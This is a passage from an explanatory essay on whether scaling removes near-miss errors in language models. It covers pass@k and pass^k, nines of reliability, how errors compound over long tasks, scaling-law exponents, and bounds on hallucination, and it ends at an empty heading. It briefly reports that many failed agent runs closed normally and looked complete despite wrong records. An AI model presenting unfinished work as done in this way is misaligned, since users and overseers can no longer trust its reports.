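# Almost-right errors in language models: whether scaling removes them, and what "almost reliable" means for deployment

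## What "almost right" means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Companies use these models to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. The best models fail only occasionally on many kinds of work. Researchers and engineers disagree about whether the remaining failures will disappear as developers build larger models with more data and computing power, and about what users can safely do with a nearly reliable system in the meantime.

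*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports, among several similar errors, that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 10314 as the product of 127 and 82. The correct product is 10414. The model had been told to reply with only the integer and had no calculator. Its answer is almost right in that four of the five digits are correct and it is off by less than one percent, which is close enough for a rough estimate but not for an invoice.

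People call a model "almost right" in three situations. It can produce an almost-right output, which is correct except for a small fault that makes it unusable as it stands. It can succeed on most tasks of a kind but fail the rest every time. Or it can succeed on most attempts at the same task and fail on the others, with nothing in the request to explain the difference.

One error can belong to more than one of these categories. Sato defines his test for deterministic decoding, in which the model always emits its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so repeating the prompt should return the same wrong number. Under that setting, the model's answer to 127 × 82 is almost right, and the problem is also one the model always fails. Most products choose tokens partly at random, so the same model may be right on one run and wrong on the next.

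### Accuracy, failure rate and nines

Accuracy is the share of attempts that a model gets right, and the failure rate is 1 minus accuracy. Most tests grade each attempt as a pass or a fail, so an almost-right output counts as a plain failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) grades office tasks such as refunds and booking changes this way. A run passes only if it meets every condition on the final state of the records, with nothing missing or extra. In about two thirds of the failed runs they examined, the model had changed some records, ended the conversation normally and received no error from its last tool. Many of those runs would have looked finished to someone who read only the closing message.

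Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% accuracy is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − accuracy), so 98% is about 1.7 nines. The same tenfold cut adds fewer percentage points as accuracy rises, with nine points gained from 90% to 99% but only 0.9 from 99% to 99.9%. Over a million requests, 90% accuracy leaves 100,000 failures, 99% leaves 10,000 and 99.9% leaves 1,000.

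A count of nines also needs a unit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines per flight hour. To compare that with three nines per answer, we need to know how many answers an hour of work takes and how many of the wrong ones do serious harm.

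### Two models that both score 90%

Suppose two models take the same test and both score 90%. The steady model solves nine tasks out of ten on every attempt and fails the tenth on every attempt. The erratic model solves every task on 90% of attempts. Rabanser and colleagues make the general point that accuracy cannot tell an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. (An agent here is a model that takes actions with software tools.)

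Two measures distinguish the models, and both require repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers who test code generation have long used it, because a programmer can run the candidate programs against tests and keep one that works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and no one can pick the best of several.

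| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | 99.999999% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

The 43% is 0.9^8, the probability that the erratic model succeeds on all eight attempts. Its pass@8 is 1 − 0.1^8, because it fails all eight with probability 0.1^8, or one in a hundred million.

The two models also need different remedies. Retrying doesn't help with the steady model, but a deployer who knows which tenth of the tasks it fails can send those to a person. The erratic model has no fixed set of failing tasks to send, but retrying works very well if there is a way to recognise a correct result.

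Real models fall between these two. If a model solves a given task with probability θ, its pass^k on that task is θ^k, and its score on a whole test is the average of θ^k over the tasks. For a fixed accuracy a, that average is lowest, at a^k, when every task has the same θ, and highest, at a, when every θ is either 0 or 1. The closer a result is to a, the more the failures are concentrated on particular tasks.

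Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed about 61% of their simulated retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on eight attempts out of eight. The second figure, called pass^8, would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, and 61% if it had either always passed or always failed each task. So GPT-4o was more or less reliable on some tasks and unreliable on many others.

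Current models differ a great deal in this respect even when their accuracy is the same. Li and colleagues ran each of 507 tasks twenty times. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model whose developer lets anyone download it, had nearly equal accuracy:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| pass^20 | 46.9% | 17.6% |
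| Tasks solved on all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved on some runs | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |

Astra resembles the steady model and Kimi-K3 the erratic one. A buyer with a good automatic check on results might prefer Kimi-K3, but without such a check Astra is the safer choice, at least for the 231 tasks. *Bank-World* (2026) reports the same reversal on a smaller set of 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none in all eight attempts, while an Opus model solved 17 at least once and six in all eight.

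Rabanser and colleagues measure this property with a single score that does not measure accuracy. For each task, they take the success rate p over repeated runs and compute (2p − 1)², then average the results over all tasks. The steady model scores 1 and the erratic model scores 0.64. A model that failed every task on every run would also score 1, so the score needs to be read alongside accuracy.

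### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

Testers cannot observe θ directly, so they run a task n times, count c successes, and estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of k-run subsets in which every run succeeded. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If a task succeeds in nine of ten runs, this method estimates pass^8 as 0.9^8, or 43%. Only nine of the 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs leave out the failure, so the subset count gives 20%. The task's true success rate may well be 90%, in which case 20% is too low. But such a task also succeeds in all ten runs about a third of the time, and the subset count then gives 100%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the subset count gives exactly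 0.9^8, the true pass^8 for that task.

Li and colleagues chose the shortcut because the subset count drops to zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it cannot rank models on hard tasks. The shortcut makes their pass^20 figures somewhat too high. For example, Kimi-K3 solved 68 of 507 tasks (13.4%) on all twenty runs, but its pass^20 is 17.6% in the table.

The subset formulas also assume that one attempt does not affect the next, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly. For example, after an agent cancels a booking, the tester must reset the records before the agent can try the task again.

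A few runs per task measure reliability only roughly when a system succeeds almost every time. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports three runs on each of 116 tasks for a system that operates Android phones. The system solved every task at least once, with a mean success rate of 98.0% and a pass^3 of 94.0%. Seven tasks had mixed results, which works out to one failed run each. Three runs are too few to show whether those seven tasks are harder for the system than the others or whether it fails about one run in fifty on any task.

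### Why longer tasks demand more nines

A task with many steps is like a series of attempts that must all succeed. The step accuracy, p, is the probability that a model gets one step right. Assume that p is the same for every step, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never repairs a mistake, so one wrong step ruins the task. The model then completes an n-step task with probability p^n. At 90% step accuracy, it has a 43% chance of completing an eight-step task, the same as the erratic model's chance of eight clean runs.

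The formula also gives the number of steps n that a model completes with probability s. If p^n = s, then n × ln(p) = ln(s), so n = ln(s) / ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation under the same assumptions. The lengths below are rounded down to whole steps, so the probability of success is at least the one stated.

| Step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
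|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | 6 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 68 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 692 steps | 223 steps |

Each extra nine of step accuracy makes the achievable length about ten times greater. This is because when step accuracy p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the failure rate per step, so the length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by that rate. Halving the failure rate therefore roughly doubles the length. This is also the simplest way to connect nines with time horizons, which express the length of task a model can complete as the time a skilled person would need.

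The assumptions are rough. Sinha and colleagues offer them only to aid intuition, and report that step accuracy declined as their test tasks went on. But models sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, which improves results. The formula gives a baseline for comparison and should not be used to forecast how any particular system will perform.

### The march of nines and the case for scale

One side of the dispute takes its slogan, "a march of nines", from Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is "just the first nine", and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He had taken a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the product was close to ready. By his recollection, Tesla then got through two or three nines in about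 five years.

Karpathy restricts the claim to work in which failures have serious consequences. This includes production software, where a mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, but not casual programming. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that self-driving developers spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, which language models now have. Karpathy replied that he was not sure how much of this the models have, and that they are still fallible and have many gaps to fill.

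By his rule, each nine takes the same amount of work, so a team that keeps working can reach as many as it wants. But the rule rests on one engineer's memory of one programme, and the work he describes is mostly running the system in the real world and fixing the kinds of cases where it fails. It is disputed whether a larger model would have fewer of these failures to begin with.

The length formula gives one reason to expect scale to help. Sinha and colleagues argue that gains in step accuracy that look negligible on short tests can multiply the length of task a model completes, so "continued investment in scaling compute might be worth the cost." On this view, a model that is right 99% of the time already has the ability and lacks only consistency, which more scale can supply. Some developers made a similar diagnosis. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel reminded the AI researcher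 Sholto Douglas of his remark a year earlier that agents were held back by the lack of "the extra nines of reliability." That diagnosis does not establish whether scale or something else will supply the missing reliability.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, said in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that he had seen nothing to suggest that reliability could be solved today, without new innovations, "simply by using more compute".

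The length formula cannot be used to decide between them. It measures how much another nine of reliability is worth once it has been reached, but not how much compute is needed to reach it, or whether more compute can reach it at all.

### Scaling and progress between generations

Scaling, in the strict sense, means increasing a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), its training data or the computing power used in training. Inference compute, the extra computation a model uses while answering, is separate. Sinha and colleagues keep the two apart in their experiments, which matters because DeepSeek-V3 without written-out reasoning failed at even four steps of their task in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, carried out more than 100.

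Most published comparisons do not isolate the effect of scaling, because they compare this year's model with last year's, and a new generation usually brings different training methods, data and tools along with any change in size. In one such comparison, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose faster. This is evidence against the idea that new releases automatically bring reliability. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer made one of those models ten times larger and changed nothing else.

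Comparing models of different sizes within one family is closer to a test of scaling, because the models share most of their design and training. Sinha and colleagues did this with the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and found that the larger models kept a simple running sum correct for many more turns.

Across model families, size is a poor guide to pass rate. On Li and colleagues' office tasks, Mistral-Large-3 (675 billion parameters) passed 4.7% of attempts, while Qwen3.8-27B (27 billion) passed 51.7%. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, raised the Qwen model to 60.8% without adding parameters. The rewards came from the same sandbox that runs the test, so part of that gain may not carry over to other work.

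## What scaling laws predict about the last errors

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to small training runs and extend to predict how a much larger model would perform. The best-known laws predict loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss has fallen smoothly over a very wide range of model sizes, which is the main quantitative reason to expect larger models to make fewer mistakes. But users care about failed tasks, such as an incorrect invoice, and predicting those from loss is much less certain than predicting loss itself.

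### The price of a tenfold cut

Researchers compute the loss on a text the model has not seen. They average −ln(probability) over the text, using the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token the model gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and a token it gave 90% adds 0.11.

In its simplest form, a scaling law is

L(C) = E + A / C^a

Here C is the training compute, and researchers estimate E, A and a from training runs. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The second term is the reducible part, and the scaling exponent a determines how fast it falls. Multiplying compute by k divides the reducible part by k^a, so cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times the compute.

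Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling-law fit in 2020. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) reports its exponents as 0.05 for compute, 0.075 for parameters and 0.095 for data. With an exponent of 0.05, cutting the loss tenfold takes 10^20 times the compute. The quoted formula has no term for irreducible loss, so the cut would apply to the whole loss.

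In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law with separate terms for parameters N and training tokens D, which researchers call the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. When a developer divides compute optimally between the two, both terms shrink at the same rate, with a compute exponent of αβ / (α + β). This exponent is smaller than either α or β because the developer has to use the added compute to increase both model size and data.

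*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the law to 240 data points. It estimated α at 0.348, close to the original 0.339, but β at 0.366, up from 0.285. The table shows what each fit implies if compute for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year.

| Fit | Exponent for compute | Compute for a tenfold cut | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | 0.05 | 10^20 times | 29 years |
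| Chinchilla, 2022 | 0.155 | 2.9 million times | 9 years |
| Chinchilla re-estimate, 2024 | 0.178 | 400,000 times | 8 years |

Small changes in the exponent greatly change the compute required, because the exponent is in the denominator of a power. The re-estimate has a standard error of about 0.02 on both α and β. Lowering both by that amount gives about 900,000 times the compute, and raising both gives about 200,000 times.

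E is hard to determine because no one can train a model with unlimited compute and measure it directly. Researchers instead infer it together with the other constants. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program searches for the best fit from every point on a grid of starting values (4,500 in the original version) and keeps the best result. Researchers choose the grid by rule of thumb.

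### Coveney and Succi's argument

The computational scientists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi judge language models by the standards of scientific simulation. They use an exponent of 0.1, which is higher than any of Kaplan's three and so favours the models. They compare this with the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. Its error falls with an exponent of 0.5, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples, which scientists already consider computationally demanding. With an exponent of 0.1, the same cut takes ten billion times the resources. They conclude that no reasonable amount of scaling will make language models reliable enough for science.

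This part of the argument is arithmetic, and it is correct for the exponents they chose. It does not depend on scaling stopping. They define a "wall" as the point where the exponent changes sign and more resources make the results worse. They accept that no one has observed this, but consider the debate about it marginal because the exponents are already too small.

They also propose a reason why the exponents are small. It runs in four steps:

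1. A neural network with nonlinear layers turns bell-shaped (Gaussian) inputs into outputs with some other distribution. Without this ability it could learn very little.
2. In complex systems, such distributions often have fat tails, which means that extreme values are fairly common.
3. Fat tails take far more data to sample accurately, so uncertainty shrinks slowly as the data grow. Coveney and Succi call this "resilience of uncertainty" and see the small exponents as its symptom.
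4. Errors in the tails pile up, and the model's output degenerates. They think this especially likely when models train on text that other models produced.

They derive only the first step, from the standard formula for transforming a probability distribution, and work it through for a network with two neurons. The second step is an analogy with turbulence and similar systems. They acknowledge in an appendix that "non-Gaussianity does not necessarily imply a fat-tailed distribution", and they note that the activation functions in practical transformers, the networks behind language models, appear to protect against long tails. They also do not measure the tails of a trained language model. The third and fourth steps are therefore conjecture. They call the degenerative outcome inevitable at one point but write elsewhere that developers can avoid it.

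The number they use to illustrate the third step is also wrong. They take a fat-tailed distribution cut off at 100 and calculate that a fourth-order measure of its spread is 100 times the standard deviation, so a researcher would need 10,000 times as many samples. But they leave out the fourth root that is part of their definition of the measure. With the root, the spread is about three times the standard deviation, and the researcher needs about ten times as many samples.

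None of this affects the arithmetic about exponents, but that has a different weakness. Coveney and Succi treat loss as if it were error, as they acknowledge. In a numerical simulation, zero error means a perfect answer, but zero loss on human text is not a sensible goal, and many small mispredictions of the next word do no harm. They reply that this difference would disappear if the models had to do quantitative scientific work, but they offer no measurements to support this.

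### What the irreducible part does to the exponent

Other researchers objected to how the exponents were estimated. If loss levels off at some value E, a curve fitted without E will look flatter than the reducible part of the loss. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026), Succi, Coveney and Hansen answer this criticism. They accept an underlying exponent of about 1/3, as in the Chinchilla law, and add a constant floor, which they call a pedestal. They show that the floor soon dominates. If it makes up 10% of the loss at the smallest scale, the overall exponent falls below 0.1 after a modest increase in scale. They conclude that scaling is just as unsustainable as before.

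An example shows why this reply is inadequate. With a floor of 0.1, their formula is L = 0.1 + 0.9 / N^(1/3). As N grows from a thousand to a million, the total loss falls from 0.19 to 0.109, which corresponds to an exponent of only 0.08. Over the same range, the reducible part falls tenfold, from 0.09 to 0.009. The exponent is small because most of the total is loss that no model could remove, which is bad for users only if that loss consists of mistakes.

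Much of the irreducible loss on ordinary text arises because several continuations are acceptable. After "She opened the", for example, even a perfect model could not know which word the writer chose. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, equates this irreducible loss with conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the fraction of the output's uncertainty that the input can resolve. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification, provided that any program with the right behaviour counts as correct, and it is lower for creative writing.

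So the floor in a scaling law for web text does not imply a floor on errors in multiplication. A ceiling of 1 means only that the question contains enough information to determine the answer. The proofs in the next section address whether a given kind of model can learn to find that answer every time.

Even without a floor, the exponents are small, and several theories explain this by the structure of the data. Succi and colleagues favour a formula by Sharma and Kaplan in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. They put d at around 100 for language models, which gives 0.04. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text, one of which is how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. On either account, a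 developer cannot change the exponent by buying more compute. But a narrow task with simpler structure might have a larger exponent than web text, so its errors would fall faster than the general loss.

### From loss to failed tasks

Task error can reach zero while loss is still well above zero, and loss can improve for a long time without fixing a particular mistake. Suppose a model gives the correct digit a probability of 60%. The loss on that digit is 0.51, which is high, but if the model always emits its most probable token, it gets the digit right every time. If the correct digit instead has a probability of 40% and a wrong one has 45%, the model is wrong every time. A modest shift in probability would fix this and barely change the average loss over a large body of text. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) warns, citing several studies, that lower loss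 does not reliably mean better task performance.

The length of the answer also matters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that appeared only in larger models, so no one could predict them by extrapolating from smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of this suddenness came from the choice of metric. They argued that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce apparent jumps, while linear or continuous ones show smooth improvement in the same models (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

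Exact match is such a metric because it counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. The p^n formula for long tasks therefore applies, with tokens in place of steps.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match over 100 tokens | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Task performance can improve quickly even when loss improves slowly. Raising per-token accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points, from 99.9% to 99.99%, adds 8.5 percentage points to the task score. A model whose per-token accuracy improves steadily can stay near zero on exact match for a long time and then climb quickly.

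Exact match makes task accuracy rise steeply in the middle of the curve, but it doesn't make the last nines easier to reach. When per-token accuracy rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, the failure rate per token falls tenfold, and the failure rate per task falls almost tenfold, from 9.5% to 1.0%. Once failures are rare, the failure rate per task is roughly the number of tokens times the failure rate per token, so each extra nine of task accuracy requires an extra nine of per-token accuracy.

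In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues showed smooth progress on addition by counting how many tokens differ from the correct answer. Critics object that an answer with few wrong tokens can still be far from the correct number. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. A model's score on this metric improves as it gets more tokens right, but a user who needs the sum can't use the answer until every digit is right.

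*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds that a smooth metric can improve even when a model has learned nothing about which answers are correct. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option gets a Brier score (a squared-error measure, where lower is better) of 1.5, while a model that always spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75. The paper concludes that some abilities appear only once the loss has fallen below a threshold, whichever metric is used.

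### Scaling laws for task scores

Researchers can avoid the detour through loss by fitting a curve directly to test scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and twelve common benchmarks. Because they trained all the models with one method, this is evidence about scaling in the strict sense. Their formula is

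−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy. When Q is close to 1, −ln(Q) is almost equal to the failure rate (0.01005 at 99%), so near the top this is a power law for failures. Every extra nine then costs the same multiple of compute. That resembles Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work, but a constant multiple is far harsher than a constant amount. If one nine takes 1,000 times the compute, the next one brings the total to a million times.

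Krajewski and colleagues assume that a model with unlimited compute would score 100%, so the formula has no irreducible error term. They offer a variant with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain ambiguous questions or label errors. A good fit to the main formula is therefore not evidence that errors eventually vanish, because they assumed that outcome when they chose the formula.

To test how well the law extrapolates, they fitted it to smaller runs and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, with errors of 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These forecasts are good enough for planning a training run, but their average error is more than twice the 0.9-point gap between 99% and 99.9%. The larger models also scored well below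 99%. Judging by the ratio of absolute to relative error, their highest score on the twelve benchmarks was around 93%, on SciQ.

When Krajewski and colleagues predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, as earlier studies had, the average error was between 4 and 5 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula in the same comparison. They attribute the larger error to first-stage errors that grow in the second stage. This is a practical reason to distrust any argument that uses an exponent for loss to draw conclusions about the last failures on a task.

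Other work gives less reason for confidence that a simple curve exists at all:

- Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back over existing data on how task performance follows loss. They found a close fit to a linear law (after a suitable transformation) in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes in the experiment could change the trend completely.
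- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale, while others level off or get worse. It replaces the formula with a neural network that learns to extend accuracy curves, which lowered the average error over 66 tasks from 3.56 to 1.99 points. The better figure is still about twice the distance from 99% to 99.9%.
- *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models performance as a function of training compute and the amount of relevant context in the prompt, with benefits that saturate. If context is what a model lacks, a developer may gain more by supplying it than by training a larger model.

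van Adrichem and colleagues work at the other end of the scale, where small models score near zero and leave no trend to extend. They give each model hints, such as part of a worked solution, and fit one curve to model size and amount of help together. This cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case they used models with at most 10^20 operations of training compute to predict the GSM8K score of a model with 10^23, and came within 3 points of its actual score of 25.9%.

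Their curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute, with an upper limit that the fit can place below 100%. If the limit is exactly 100%, the failure rate near the top falls approximately as a power law in compute, which agrees with the formula from Apple. If the limit is 99.5%, the model never reaches 99.9%. Scores of 26%, or even 93%, are too low to distinguish the two cases.

### Scaling laws for uncertainty

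Inconsistency between runs is one form of unreliability, and it may also shrink with scale. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods of estimating how uncertain a model is about its output. Some ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree, while others use token probabilities. On trivia questions, school mathematics and short programs, larger models within the open families tested gave lower uncertainty estimates, which the paper describes as an empirical scaling law.

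This supports the view that larger models are more consistent, but not that they are more often right, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also has low uncertainty. The steady model from the previous section always fails the same tenth of its tasks, yet it would look perfectly certain by any method based on disagreement between answers. Lower uncertainty can make the remaining errors harder to catch, since a deployer who sends only the uncertain cases to a person would miss them.

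### The argument that scale repairs reliability

Supporters of scaling often see unreliability as the most encouraging kind of weakness, and worry more about problems that a model never solves. A language model produces a probability distribution over outputs. If it solves a problem on 78% of attempts, it can already solve the problem and only has to assign more probability to the right answers. Scores on almost every benchmark have risen with scale, so supporters would expect a larger model to improve from 78% to 94%.

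Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argues the opposite. In his view, scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and they concern word prediction, not comprehension. His main example is xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still invented facts and made mistakes in basic mathematics. This comparison between generations rests on a handful of errors that he and others noticed. The scaling laws would also lead us to expect such errors, because with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, 15 times the compute cuts the reducible loss by only about a third. The example is therefore weak evidence against the laws, though it does count against the expectation that one large jump in compute would make a model dependable.

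The supporters' argument also has a problem, which appears when percentages are converted into failure rates. Going from 78% to 94% cuts failures from 22% to 6%, or by a factor of 3.7. Going from 99% to 99.9% cuts them by a factor of 10. If failures follow a pure power law and the first improvement took 100 times the compute, the second would take about 3,500 times the compute, after the roughly 570-fold increase needed to get from 94% to 99%. An S-curve with a limit of 100% lowers the 3,500 to about 1,300. So even if scaling keeps working as before, the 0.9-point gain requires a much larger increase in compute than the 16-point gain.

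We also don't know whether the trend continues, and we can learn very little about this from the early part of the curve. The next table compares two imaginary models that both go from 78% to 94% with 100 times the compute. In one, the whole failure rate falls as a power law. In the other, 1% of tasks fail at any scale, perhaps because the answer key is wrong or the request leaves out something essential, and only the rest of the failure rate falls as a power law.

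| Compute | Failure rate if all failures respond to scale | Failure rate if 1% never respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 100 | 6% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

After a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the two differ by only 0.6 points, well below the average forecasting error that Krajewski and colleagues found over a much shorter extrapolation. But the first model can still reach 99.9%, while the second can never pass 99%. A rise from 78% to 94% is good evidence that scale removes many failures, but almost no evidence about whether the last 1% are failures of the same kind.

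Repeated runs are more informative than the average score here, because the argument assumes that the model already succeeds some of the time. In the office tasks from the previous section, most of Kimi-K3's failed runs were on tasks that it solved on other runs, so it is reasonable to say that it can do those tasks and needs to become more dependable at them. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs were on tasks that it never solved. Astra might solve a few of these once in fifty attempts, but it cannot do the rest at all, so a larger model would have to gain a new ability rather than succeed more often at something Astra can already do.

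## Arguments that some errors survive at any scale

Fitted curves cannot show whether scaling reduces the last 1% of failures. Several theorists have instead proved that some errors must occur however large a model becomes. Every such proof depends on assumptions about the task, the training data or the model's freedom to decline a question, so it can be correct and still not apply to a deployer's intended use.

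### Generating text and judging it

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They begin with base models, which have been trained only to imitate text. They assume that this training text contains no errors, which makes the model's task easier.

They divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model produces a text from E. They then define an easier job, Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier sees one text at a time and labels it valid or invalid. Half the texts come from the training distribution and half are random picks from E. Any language model can do this job by accepting a text when it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. If err_iiv is the share of texts it labels wrongly, then

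err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The term |V| / |E| is small when there are many more wrong texts than right ones. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The inequality comes from following the two kinds of labelling mistake:

1. The classifier accepts an error. The model gives every such text a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates these errors at least as often as a random pick from E would turn them up.
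2. The classifier rejects a valid text. If the training distribution often produces texts below the threshold, a model with a small δ must produce texts below the threshold about as often. Valid texts can account for at most |V| / |E| of that probability, because each has at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors.

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of text makes up only half of the classifier's test.

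Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration. It is small if a model imitates the training distribution well at one threshold, whereas calibration usually means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a developer could otherwise lower the loss just by scaling the probabilities of the accepted texts up or down.

Model size does not appear in the inequality. A larger model makes fewer errors only if it becomes better at distinguishing valid text from invalid text, as it does for spelling. Some errors depend on the type of model. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Those two words did not show whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so the models were wrong at least half the time on an even mix of the two. A model that reads the whole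 sentence does not have this limit. Similarly, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### Facts that appear once in training

Birthdays are harder because no pattern connects a name to a date. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that uses the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so with at least 99% probability

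err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

A model can memorise a birthday it has seen once, so the birthdays it cannot know are those of people it has never seen. Alan Turing devised a way to use singletons, the people who appear exactly once, to estimate how often unseen people will come up. If a fifth of the training examples concern singletons, about a fifth of future questions will concern people who do not appear in the data. A base model that imitates its training text will give most of those people a date anyway, and about one in 365 of those dates will be right.

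Suppose the data contain 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them concern people who appear nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so a base model with δ = 0 errs on at least 18.0% of questions drawn in the same way. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can keep the error rate below 20.1%, so the bound is nearly exact. With the same singleton rate but only one million statements, the bound falls to 7.7%, and with 10,000 it no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

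More parameters do not change this result. More data help if they lower the singleton rate, but new text also introduces new obscure people.

The guarantee also depends on technical assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala (2024), which in its general form guarantees nothing once the training corpus is larger than roughly the number of unseen statements divided by a sparsity constant. Kalai and Vempala remove the dependence on corpus size by adding an assumption about probabilities. *Innovation* also separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim that it does so at a particular rate.

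Kalai and colleagues write that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. Its δ would be large because it would not imitate ordinary text, but a product doesn't need to do that. Developers already train base models further, and the GPT-4 charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning.

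Their framework also counts all errors equally, whether a biography has one wrong date or is wholly invented, so it can't be used to determine whether almost-right outputs become more or less common as models improve.

### Why tests reward guessing

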